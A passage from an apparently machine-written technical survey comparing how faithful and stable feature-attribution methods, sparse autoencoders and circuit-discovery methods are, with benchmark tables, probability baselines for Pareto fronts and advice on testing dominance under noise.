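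These findings are only a starting point. Two of the three come from one set of studies, which shares two authors with POE. Tadesse and colleagues also did not test whether people do better at these tasks when they can set the weights. And a user who knows that robustness matters more than faithfulness for a task still doesn't know how much faithfulness to give up. The choice of weight can change which feature the explanation ranks as most important. When Tadesse and colleagues used weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for a cubic function, agreement on the most important feature was between 0.78 and 0.85, where 1 means full agreement.

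Limits are often easier to justify than weights. An auditor could set a maximum faithfulness loss and choose the simplest explanation that stays within it. Someone with a "what if" question could choose the changes of interest, require a minimum accuracy in predicting their effects, and take the most robust explanation that qualifies. If the explanations near the limit differ as much as the aircraft diagrams with two and five questions, it is worth comparing several before deciding.

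## What benchmarks show about one method beating the rest

Many people will choose an existing explanation method instead of computing an optimal one. Benchmarks can help them choose by scoring several methods on the same models and data. If a benchmark's makers have no method of their own to promote, it is also more independent than a test like POE's, which used the same losses that POE minimises. Most benchmark makers conclude that no method is best at everything, but how much this means depends on how often it would happen by chance.

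### What chance alone would produce

Suppose $k$ criteria rank $n$ methods independently and at random, without ties. A particular method comes first on every criterion with probability $(1/n)^k$. At most one method can do so, so the chance that some method does is

$$n \times \frac{1}{n^k} = n^{1-k}$$

If the criteria are unrelated and each of ten methods is equally likely to come first on any of them, the chance that one method comes first on all of them is 10% with two criteria and 1% with three. A table without an overall winner is therefore the normal result even when the criteria are unrelated.

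One can also work out how many methods to expect on the Pareto front. With two criteria, list the methods from best to worst on the first. The method in position $i$ is undominated only if it beats all the methods above it on the second criterion, which has probability $1/i$. The expected number of undominated methods is

$$E_2(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i}$$

With three criteria, the method in position $i$ is undominated if no method above it beats it on both remaining criteria. On average $E_2(i)$ of the first $i$ methods are undominated on those two, and each is equally likely to be among them, so the probability is $E_2(i)/i$ and

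$$E_3(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{E_2(i)}{i}$$

For ten methods, $E_2$ is about 2.9 and $E_3$ about 5.1. With three unrelated criteria, half the methods would be Pareto-optimal.

The fact that no method is best at everything is therefore weak evidence that faithfulness and stability conflict. A negative correlation between the two, or many more undominated methods than these averages, would be stronger evidence. Even that would apply only to the methods in the table, and a new method might still beat them all.

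### OpenXAI: small models and tabular data

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods and a control that assigns scores at random. They used a logistic regression and a small neural network for each of eight tabular datasets, one synthetic and seven real, on subjects such as credit, bail and heart disease. For their main measure of faithfulness, they added slight noise to the highest-scoring features and recorded how much the predicted probability changed, averaged over different numbers of features. A larger change indicates greater faithfulness. For stability, they used the three relative measures described earlier.

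The table shows results for the neural network trained on HELOC, a dataset of home equity loan applications. Stability here is relative representation stability on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better.

| Method | Change in prediction (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.082 ± 0.003 | 10.85 ± 0.07 | Nothing |
| Gradient | 0.081 ± 0.003 | 3.00 ± 0.23 | Nothing |
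| LIME | 0.081 ± 0.003 | 10.32 ± 0.05 | Gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.079 ± 0.003 | 2.03 ± 0.09 | Nothing |
| Gradient × input | 0.046 ± 0.002 | 3.18 ± 0.29 | Gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| SHAP | 0.044 ± 0.002 | 10.54 ± 0.02 | Four methods |
| Random scores | 0.042 ± 0.002 | 11.52 ± 0.01 | All six methods |

Three of the six real methods are undominated, meaning no other method beats them on both faithfulness and stability. This is close to the 2.45 expected by chance. The rank correlation between faithfulness and stability is −0.20 for the six methods but +0.25 with the random control, which is worst on both. A few bad methods can hide a conflict among the good ones, so it is better to calculate the correlation without controls.

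The Pareto front is also uncertain. Integrated Gradients is clearly the most stable method, and its faithfulness score is only 0.003 below SmoothGrad's, a gap of one standard error of either score. It trails the gradient by even less. If both gaps are noise, Integrated Gradients could be the best method on both criteria.

Integrated Gradients had the best representation stability on all eight neural networks. On four of them it also led or tied for first on faithfulness to three decimal places, while another method was more faithful on the other four. If the two rankings were random and had no ties, we would expect the same method to lead both on only one or two of the eight networks. These results support Integrated Gradients as a good all-round choice for small tabular models, but not as the best method in every case.

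Averaging over datasets would hide large reversals. On German Credit, gradient × input and SHAP were the most faithful methods for the neural network, at 0.065 and 0.063, compared with 0.030 for random scores. On Adult Income, they were at 0.071 and 0.068, about the same as random scores at 0.069.

Some of the differences arise because the methods measure different things. For logistic regression, OpenXAI also compares each explanation with a "ground truth", and the plain gradient matches it almost perfectly on every dataset, which means the ground truth ranks features by the model's coefficients. SHAP values also depend on how far each feature is from its average, so SHAP can describe an applicant correctly and still rank the features differently from the ground truth.

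SmoothGrad's result in the table is surprising, because Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues had found it the most stable method on the same measure. The earlier study altered the inputs with noise of 0.05, while OpenXAI used only 0.00001. When the inputs change so little, random variation from a method's own sampling can dominate the measure, which probably explains why SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP all score almost as badly as random explanations. OpenXAI sets a random seed for each method, but two successive explanations may still use different draws.

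### LATEC: images and three-dimensional data

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a much larger benchmark for computer vision. It tests 17 methods with 11 measures of faithfulness, six of robustness and three of complexity. The inputs are images, volumes (such as medical scans) and point clouds (three-dimensional shapes recorded as sets of points), with three datasets and three network architectures for each type. Because the raw scores are hard to compare, Klein and colleagues rank the methods on each measure and average the ranks.

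They recommend Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, as a first choice because it "consistently" ranks among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. But they add that no method ranks consistently high on every criterion and type of input. On images, Expected Gradients had the best average rank for robustness, but DeepLIFT SHAP, a relative of SHAP for neural networks, had a better average rank for faithfulness.

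The recommendation does not hold for point clouds. The table gives the average ranks of the 14 methods tested on them, where 1 is best. The three attention methods take their scores from the weights a transformer uses to combine parts of its input.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Dominated by, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.2 | 13.2 | Nothing |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.3 | 8.8 | Nothing |
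| DeepLIFT | 5.8 | 9.0 | Guided backpropagation |
| Gradient × input | 6.7 | 8.8 | Guided backpropagation |
| Kernel SHAP | 7.0 | 9.0 | Guided backpropagation |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 7.3 | Nothing |
| Gradient | 7.9 | 6.7 | Nothing |
| Expected Gradients | 8.0 | 7.5 | Gradient |
| Raw attention | 8.0 | 4.7 | Nothing |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 8.2 | 7.0 | Gradient |
| Occlusion | 8.5 | 10.5 | Guided backpropagation |
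| Attention rollout | 8.7 | 4.0 | Nothing |
| Relevance-filtered attention | 8.9 | 2.8 | Nothing |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 9.4 | 5.7 | Raw attention |

Expected Gradients is about average on both criteria, and the plain gradient dominates it. LIME is the most faithful method and the least robust.

This table does show signs of a conflict. Seven of the 14 methods are undominated, whereas random rankings would leave an average of 3.3 undominated, and seven or more only about 1% of the time. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.70. However, methods from the same family tend to behave alike, so the table provides less independent evidence than 14 unrelated methods would. The attention methods also work only on transformers, so they have results for just one of the three architectures. Excluding them weakens the correlation to −0.56.

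However, the conflict does not appear in the volume data, where the correlation is +0.16 and four of the 17 methods are undominated, close to the 3.4 expected by chance. Oddly, three of the 11 faithfulness measures produce identical rankings of the 17 methods, and the ranks rise almost in the order the methods are listed. Perhaps the scores were tied and the software sorted them by position. Without those three measures, the correlation would be +0.35.

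Even on point clouds, the result depends on the choice of measures. With only infidelity and max-sensitivity, the two measures in Yeh and colleagues' work, the correlation changes from −0.70 to +0.50, largely because of the attention methods. Relevance-filtered attention comes first on both LATEC's sufficiency measure and max-sensitivity, but it ranks 13th out of 14 on a measure that deletes the most important points first.

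Klein and colleagues found such disagreements throughout the benchmark. On images, they tested whether the measures of one criterion agreed about a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. The measures did so in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and one CAM method. In response, they use many measures and report the spread of the ranks as well as the average. This limits the effect of a single unusual measure, but if the measures define different quantities, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, an average rank does not measure what any particular user wants to know.

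### Newer comparisons of tabular methods

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) tests LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation (also called occlusion) on logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models across 32 datasets. The study groups the results by the models' F1 score, a measure of predictive accuracy, and separates cases that all the models classified correctly from cases they all got wrong. The table shows average results for the correctly classified cases in the largest group, which has F1 scores of 70% to 75%. Faithfulness measures how well the scores a method gives to features match the changes in the model's output when those features are altered.

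| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.196 | 0.170 | 0.375 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.450 | 1.110 | 1.765 |
| Feature ablation | 0.905 | 0.134 | 0.837 |

Feature ablation is better than both LIME and Kernel SHAP on faithfulness and average sensitivity in this group. It dominates Kernel SHAP in all 20 groups and LIME in ten of them, so it is best on both criteria in ten groups. When max-sensitivity replaces average sensitivity, LIME is the most stable method in every group, and no method is best on both criteria in any group.

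Feature ablation also has an unfair advantage on the faithfulness measure, because it scores features by replacing them with a baseline and the measure relies on similar changes, a problem noted in the study. On a second measure, which removes features in order of importance, the three methods differ by at most a few hundredths. Sarpong and Commey describe the extreme case, in which completeness is a criterion and methods that satisfy the completeness axiom pass automatically.

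Kernel SHAP may have done badly because of its settings. It used 200 samples per explanation, which is too few to determine separate scores for the 1,776 features in one dataset. Conti and colleagues found SHAP's rankings more stable than LIME's and noted that earlier studies agreed, but they measured stability across repeated runs on the same input.

Two of the stability figures are also inconsistent. In the correctly classified group with the highest F1 scores, LIME's average sensitivity is 0.374 and its max-sensitivity is 0.344. An average cannot exceed the maximum of the same numbers, so the two measures must come from different perturbations or different calculations.

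*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on many good models for each of two datasets. On California house prices, the correlation between the method's rankings and the models' behaviour was 0.711 for LIME and 0.626 for SHAP. On wine quality, it was 0.313 for LIME and 0.290 for SHAP. LIME's explanations also changed slightly less on both datasets under transformations that should not matter, so LIME dominates SHAP on these two criteria. However, if each comparison were a coin flip, one of the two methods would still win all four one time in eight.

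A benchmark can also use artificial data for which each feature's true importance is known. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) introduces a method that multiplies the gradient by a matrix summarising the model's gradients on its training data, which suppresses unusual gradient directions. The method then multiplies the result for each feature by that feature's distance from its average. In three artificial tasks, five or six of 20 features affected the outcome and the rest were noise. Averaged over four random seeds, AGOP-IxG had the highest rank correlation with the true importances in every task. On the task with interacting features, it scored 0.534, compared with 0.466 for SHAP and 0.230 for LIME.

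But "true importance" here means importance in the formula that generated the data, not in the trained network. The networks fitted their training data perfectly but classified only 84% to 85% of new cases correctly on the two nonlinear tasks. They had probably learned to use some of the noise features, in which case a faithful explanation should give those features some weight. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier artificial benchmarks, and designed synthetic data for which the most accurate model must use the same features as the formula that generates the data.

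Katakam also ran the ROAR retraining test on two real datasets. AGOP-IxG came last of five methods on Adult Income and third on credit card default data. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were the top two on Adult Income and the bottom two on the credit card data. All the differences were small, and Katakam concludes that no method is clearly better on real data. The comparison does not include input robustness, so it cannot show whether any method is best at both faithfulness and robustness.

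### Text, images and claims for new methods

Benchmarks for text do not always include stability. *EvalxNLP* (2025) scores explanations on faithfulness, complexity and plausibility (agreement with human reasoning), so an unstable method could rank first. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) does include sensitivity to small changes in the input, along with four measures of faithfulness and two of complexity. It examines whether explanation methods perform equally well for different genders, since an average over all texts would hide any gap. OpenXAI found such gaps in tabular data, especially in the faithfulness of SHAP and gradient × input on Adult Income.

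*DeepFaith* (2025) covers 12 combinations of model and dataset across images, text and tables. It compares its own method with established ones by their average rank on ten measures of faithfulness. It also uses ten faithfulness measures to filter out poor explanations when preparing its training examples. If these are the same ten, a high rank shows that the training worked but provides little independent evidence of faithfulness. The ranking also leaves out stability, so it cannot show that one method beats the rest on both faithfulness and stability.

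Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, report that their method outperforms LIME and Kernel SHAP on artificial and real data. VARSHAP adds noise to the input and scores each feature by how much the variance of the output falls when that feature is known. It combines these reductions with the Shapley formula but, unlike SHAP, is unaffected by the model's behaviour far from the input. For a linear model with independent noise, the size of a feature's score is its squared coefficient times the variance of its noise. A feature that raises the output therefore gets the same score as one that lowers it by the same amount. Even if VARSHAP beat every other method on the benchmark, it would not suit someone who needs to know the direction of an effect.

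The stability criterion may also penalise a method for the model's behaviour. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that current robustness tests largely ignore differences in the model's outputs. They propose a stricter definition of similar inputs and use a generative network to produce them, so that the test reveals weaknesses in the attribution method rather than in the model. Changing the definition of similar inputs could change how the methods rank, even if every explanation stayed the same.

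### How to test dominance with noisy scores

Random error can easily make a benchmark miss a universal winner. Suppose one of ten methods really is better than each of the other nine on both criteria, always by one standard error of the difference. It has an 84% chance of coming out ahead in any one comparison, but it has to come out ahead in all 18. If the comparisons were independent, that would happen only 4% of the time. The true figure is higher because the comparisons all involve the same method and so are not independent.

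A fair test would therefore report the uncertainty of the differences between methods. Separate standard errors for each method, as in OpenXAI, are not enough. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard errors of two methods and $r$ is the correlation between their scores on the same inputs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2 r s_A s_B}$$

In the HELOC table, SmoothGrad leads Integrated Gradients by 0.003, and both standard errors are 0.003. That lead is 0.7 standard errors of the difference if the two methods' scores are uncorrelated across inputs ($r = 0$), but 3.2 standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance, if $r = 0.95$. A correlation that high is plausible because some inputs are more sensitive than others under any explanation. Readers cannot tell from the published figures which value of $r$ is closer to the truth.

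To show that method $A$ is better than $B$ on every criterion, one can test each criterion separately at the 5% level and require all the tests to succeed. This requires no correction for multiple testing, because if the claim is false, it is false on at least one criterion, and that test succeeds by mistake at most 5% of the time. Dominance also allows ties, but no experiment can prove that two scores are exactly equal. To show that $A$ is no worse than $B$ on a criterion, researchers should therefore decide in advance the largest loss that would not matter, and show that $A$'s loss is smaller.

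The bootstrap can show how much a whole Pareto front depends on the choice of test inputs. It repeatedly draws a new sample from those inputs, with some appearing several times and others not at all. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) does this for a different trade-off, between the length of language models' reasoning and their trustworthiness. It draws 10,000 samples for each of four benchmarks and scores every method on the same sample each time. The original front reappeared exactly in 95.3% of the samples on one benchmark but in only 30.8% on another. Even on that benchmark, one method was on the front in 99.8% of samples. Reporting how often each method is on the front is therefore more informative than presenting one front as certain.

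The bootstrap accounts only for the choice of test inputs. A claim about methods in general also needs several datasets, architectures and training runs, with results reported separately for each so that readers can see where the ranking reverses. Researchers should give each method the same amount of tuning and computing time, and choose its settings on inputs that aren't used in the final comparison. Klein and colleagues chose settings partly by inspecting the heatmaps, whereas OpenXAI used default values. Neither approach shows whether a losing method would have won with better settings.

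Finally, the test should include a faithfulness measure that none of the methods optimises, and a minimum level of faithfulness to exclude constant explanations.

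## Explanations of a network's internal parts

Feature attribution relates a model's output to its inputs but leaves out what the network does in between, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability study. Two of their main tools are sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler parts, and circuits, small subnetworks thought to carry out particular tasks. Both have their own versions of faithfulness and stability. On an image network, one type of sparse autoencoder comes close to being best at both faithfulness and stability. A newer circuit method seems more stable than the standard one and no less faithful, but circuits still vary a great deal.

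### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A single number often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations $h$ as a combination of a few learned features from a large dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

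A learned feature is a direction in activation space, given by a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, rather than an input such as income. Its entry in $z$ measures how active it is. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. ReLU SAEs encourage this with a penalty on total activity, TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest entries, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature.

One measure of faithfulness is explained variance, the share of the variation in $h$ that $\hat h$ reproduces. Another is how much worse the network predicts the next word when $\hat h$ replaces $h$. To measure stability, researchers train the SAE again with a different random seed and count how many features have a close match in the other run, usually defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The network being explained stays fixed, so this measures stability to the method's random draws rather than retraining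 stability.

### Different seeds, different features

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with two random seeds and reported that training was robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement with larger TopK SAEs. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order, shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

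Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or raised $k$, and rose with longer training. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. Its cosine similarity with its counterpart in the other SAE was only 0.10. Anyone who studies a single SAE will therefore miss meaningful features that would have appeared with another seed.

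In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Removing stable features harmed explained variance and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to punctuation or word fragments.

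An SAE can be unstable across seeds even when it has learned real structure. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle. Three directions at 0°, 120° and 240° can reproduce any point exactly, using at most two of them at a time. Directions at 60°, 180° and 300° work equally well, but the closest match between the two sets has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature counts as shared. The two sets share only the plane that contains the circle. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where unstable features from different seeds lay in much the same subspace. They also built artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but a feature learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

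More training helps only up to a point. In GPT-2, the unstable share of features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The choice of $k$ can matter more. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$ and almost none with $k = 256$. Six statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features were stable, with a score of 0.869 where guessing gives 0.5, so users may be able to identify features that are likely to be unstable without training several SAEs.

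### Stability against reconstruction

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared eleven SAEs of five types on both criteria. The table shows seven of them. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable features | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | Nothing |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | Nothing |
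| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | Nothing |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | Nothing |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | Nothing |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | HierarchicalTopK |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | JumpReLU with 93 |

The first five rows make up the Pareto front, where every gain in explained variance comes with a loss of stability. No TopK SAE is on the front, but JumpReLU needs 93 active features to match the explained variance that TopK reaches with 80, and an explanation with fewer active features is easier to read. If the number of active features is a third criterion, ten of the eleven SAEs are Pareto-optimal, and the other falls short by only 0.1 percentage points of stable features.

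A different design can move the front. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, point out that an ordinary SAE can place its features anywhere, including in directions unrelated to the data. They require each feature to be close to a weighted average of real activations:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $D$ are the features, and $C$ contains 32,000 cluster centres that represent the data. The weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The correction $\Lambda$ must stay small, but without it the SAE reconstructs less well, so Fel and colleagues recommend the relaxed version, RA-SAE. They tested it on the image network DINOv2, alongside ordinary SAEs and two older methods based on non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They measured stability as the average cosine similarity of matched features across four runs.

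| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

RA-SAE dominates the ReLU SAE and semi-NMF, and falls short of the ideal point by only 0.6 percentage points of explained variance and 0.006 of stability. Fel and colleagues also tested how well individual features detect known objects in collages, which neither criterion measures. The best RA-SAE feature for each object detected it with 94% accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81% for TopK.

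Part of the gain in stability may come from how the method starts. In the published pseudocode, each dictionary begins as a fixed list of cluster centres instead of random directions. If the four runs used the same centres, they began with the same features, so less of each run depended on the seed. RA-SAE's features are also concentrated in far fewer directions than TopK's, which tends to raise the cosine similarity between any two dictionaries.

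Gerasimov and colleagues achieved a similar combination with a different method. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features most likely to reappear and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE had fewer unstable features than an ordinary TopK SAE and explained nearly as much variance. Like averaging SHAP values over retrained models, this method requires several training runs. They do not claim that a single run could achieve the same result.

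Explained variance is also an incomplete measure of quality. *SAEBench* (2025) therefore adds tests of what people can do with the features, such as removing a misleading correlation from a classifier or making a model forget a topic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to tell improved designs apart, so it uses artificial data with known features. It confirms that better reconstruction does not reliably mean better features. The Matching Pursuit SAE, for example, improved its reconstruction by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the true ones. A design that comes close to the ideal point on reconstruction and stability could still fail such a test.

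### When a circuit is faithful

A language model consists of components, such as attention heads, that pass their outputs to later components. A circuit is a small set of these connections, or edges, that is supposed to account for one behaviour. For example, a researcher might want to know how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The clean input is "The book on the table" and the corrupted input is "The books on the table". Let $M$ be the probability of a singular verb minus that of a plural verb. To test a circuit, one runs the clean input but holds every edge outside the circuit at the value it had for the corrupted input. In the version of Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, faithfulness is the share of the model's change in $M$ that the circuit reproduces:

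$$\Phi = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}}(\text{clean}) - M(\text{corrupted})}{M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{corrupted})}, \qquad U = \lvert 1 - \Phi \rvert$$

If $M$ changes by 0.8 in the full model and by 0.6 in the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75 and the unfaithfulness $U$ is 0.25. If $M$ changes by only 0.01 in the full model and by 0.21 in the circuit, the difference is still 0.2, but $U$ is 20 because the difference is divided by 0.01. Wu and colleagues found values this high for individual sentences and traced them mainly to small denominators rather than bad circuits.

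As with removed input features, the result depends on what replaces the missing parts. In *CircuitKIT*, a toolkit with thirteen methods for finding circuits, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn that switching the replacement between zeros, averages and values from other inputs can reverse the ranking of methods.

### How much circuits vary

The usual measure of stability for circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested EAP-IG, a standard method that estimates the importance of edges from gradients, on three language models and three tasks. When the examples were resampled 100 times, the average index was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 edges with that index share about 72 edges. The paper tentatively suggests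 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which would require about 89 shared edges.

Some of this variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2, the exact effect of an edge typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. The gradient-based estimates varied by more than their average size because the method adds noise.

Changing the method's settings can have an even larger effect. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. The table compares each circuit with the median circuit. In the year task, the model has to complete a date with a later year than the one given. The error is the share of examples on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

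| Task | Circuit error | Overlap with the median circuit | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 0.19–0.20, except one at 0.41 | 0.09–1.00 | 0.41 |
| Verb agreement | 0.73–0.76 | 0.53–1.00 | 0.75 |

In the year task, six circuits are almost equally faithful although some share very few edges, so there may be no single correct circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work by Méloux and colleagues, who checked every candidate in toy models and found that several different circuits can meet the usual criteria at once. It argues that different circuits can carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for one model and one task. The circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, but what they did was practically uncorrelated.

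Some studies find more stable circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuit that separates living from non-living things. Three runs with different seeds and examples gave equally faithful circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.8 to 1.0. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to construct vectors that change a model's behaviour, and these vectors can be more stable than the circuits' edges. For flattery, the circuits from different samples had a Jaccard index of 0.58, but the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

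A better scoring rule can improve stability too. EAP-IG applies Integrated Gradients to edges, so it multiplies an edge's average gradient along the path by its total change. CEAP, from Wu and colleagues, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step. Suppose the input rises from 0 to 1 and the output is $y_1^2 + 0.8\,y_2$, where $y_1 = x^2$ and $y_2 = x$. The first term contributes 1 and the second 0.8. EAP-IG scores them ⅔ and 0.8, which is the wrong order, while CEAP scores them 1 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks such separate contributions correctly.

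In experiments on four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and their unfaithfulness was comparable. If "comparable" means no worse, CEAP dominates EAP-IG wherever its overlap is higher.

But no scoring rule can remove variation that comes from the model. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 for each sentence in the verb task, the circuits fell into two groups by sentence pattern, with heavy overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in countless ways.

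### Does stability lead to faithfulness?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that robustness should help uncover faithful explanations. Without it, many rival interpretations can fit the same behaviour. An interpretation that holds across runs and inputs is more likely to reflect the mechanism the model uses, and whatever several robust interpretations have in common deserves more trust. By the paper's standards, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) currently fail on reproducibility.

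There is something to this argument when a question has only one right answer, such as which edge has the largest average effect. If each independent run finds the answer with probability $q$, two runs are both right with probability $q^2$, so they must agree at least that often. If they agree with probability $a$, then

$$q \le \sqrt{a}$$

Runs that agree 36% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time, so low stability limits how often a method can be right. Runs that always agree may still all be wrong, so high stability does not show that a method is right. If several answers are equally good, as in the circle example, low stability is not a sign of error.

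The experiments fit this asymmetry. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply, revealing a problem that the plausible descriptions had hidden.

An explanation can also be stable without being faithful. In the table of circuits above, the verb circuits resembled one another more than the year circuits did, yet their predictions differed from the full model's on about three quarters of the examples. Convex NMF was the most stable method in the comparison by Fel and colleagues but had the worst reconstruction.

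Averages from Méloux and colleagues offer uncertain support for Lee and colleagues. Overlap was 0.561 and error 0.440 with resampled examples, 0.790 and 0.300 with new datasets, and 0.799 and 0.150 with reworded prompts. The low error with reworded prompts may reflect the choice of tasks, because that test left out verb agreement, where errors were high.

A standard method can also make the same mistake every time. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that if a model handles some examples in one way and the rest in another, existing methods can merge the two mechanisms into a single circuit. With enough examples, the averages stabilize and every run may return the same merged circuit, even if the model never uses the whole circuit on any one example. The paper proposes grouping examples that the model processes similarly and finding a circuit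 for each group.

Lee and colleagues concede that reproducibility is necessary but not sufficient. They imagine a translation model whose training data mention no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. It might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or it might detect men. Both readings fit every example in the data, so repeating the analysis cannot distinguish them. That requires testing the model on a sentence about a male nurse or a female doctor.
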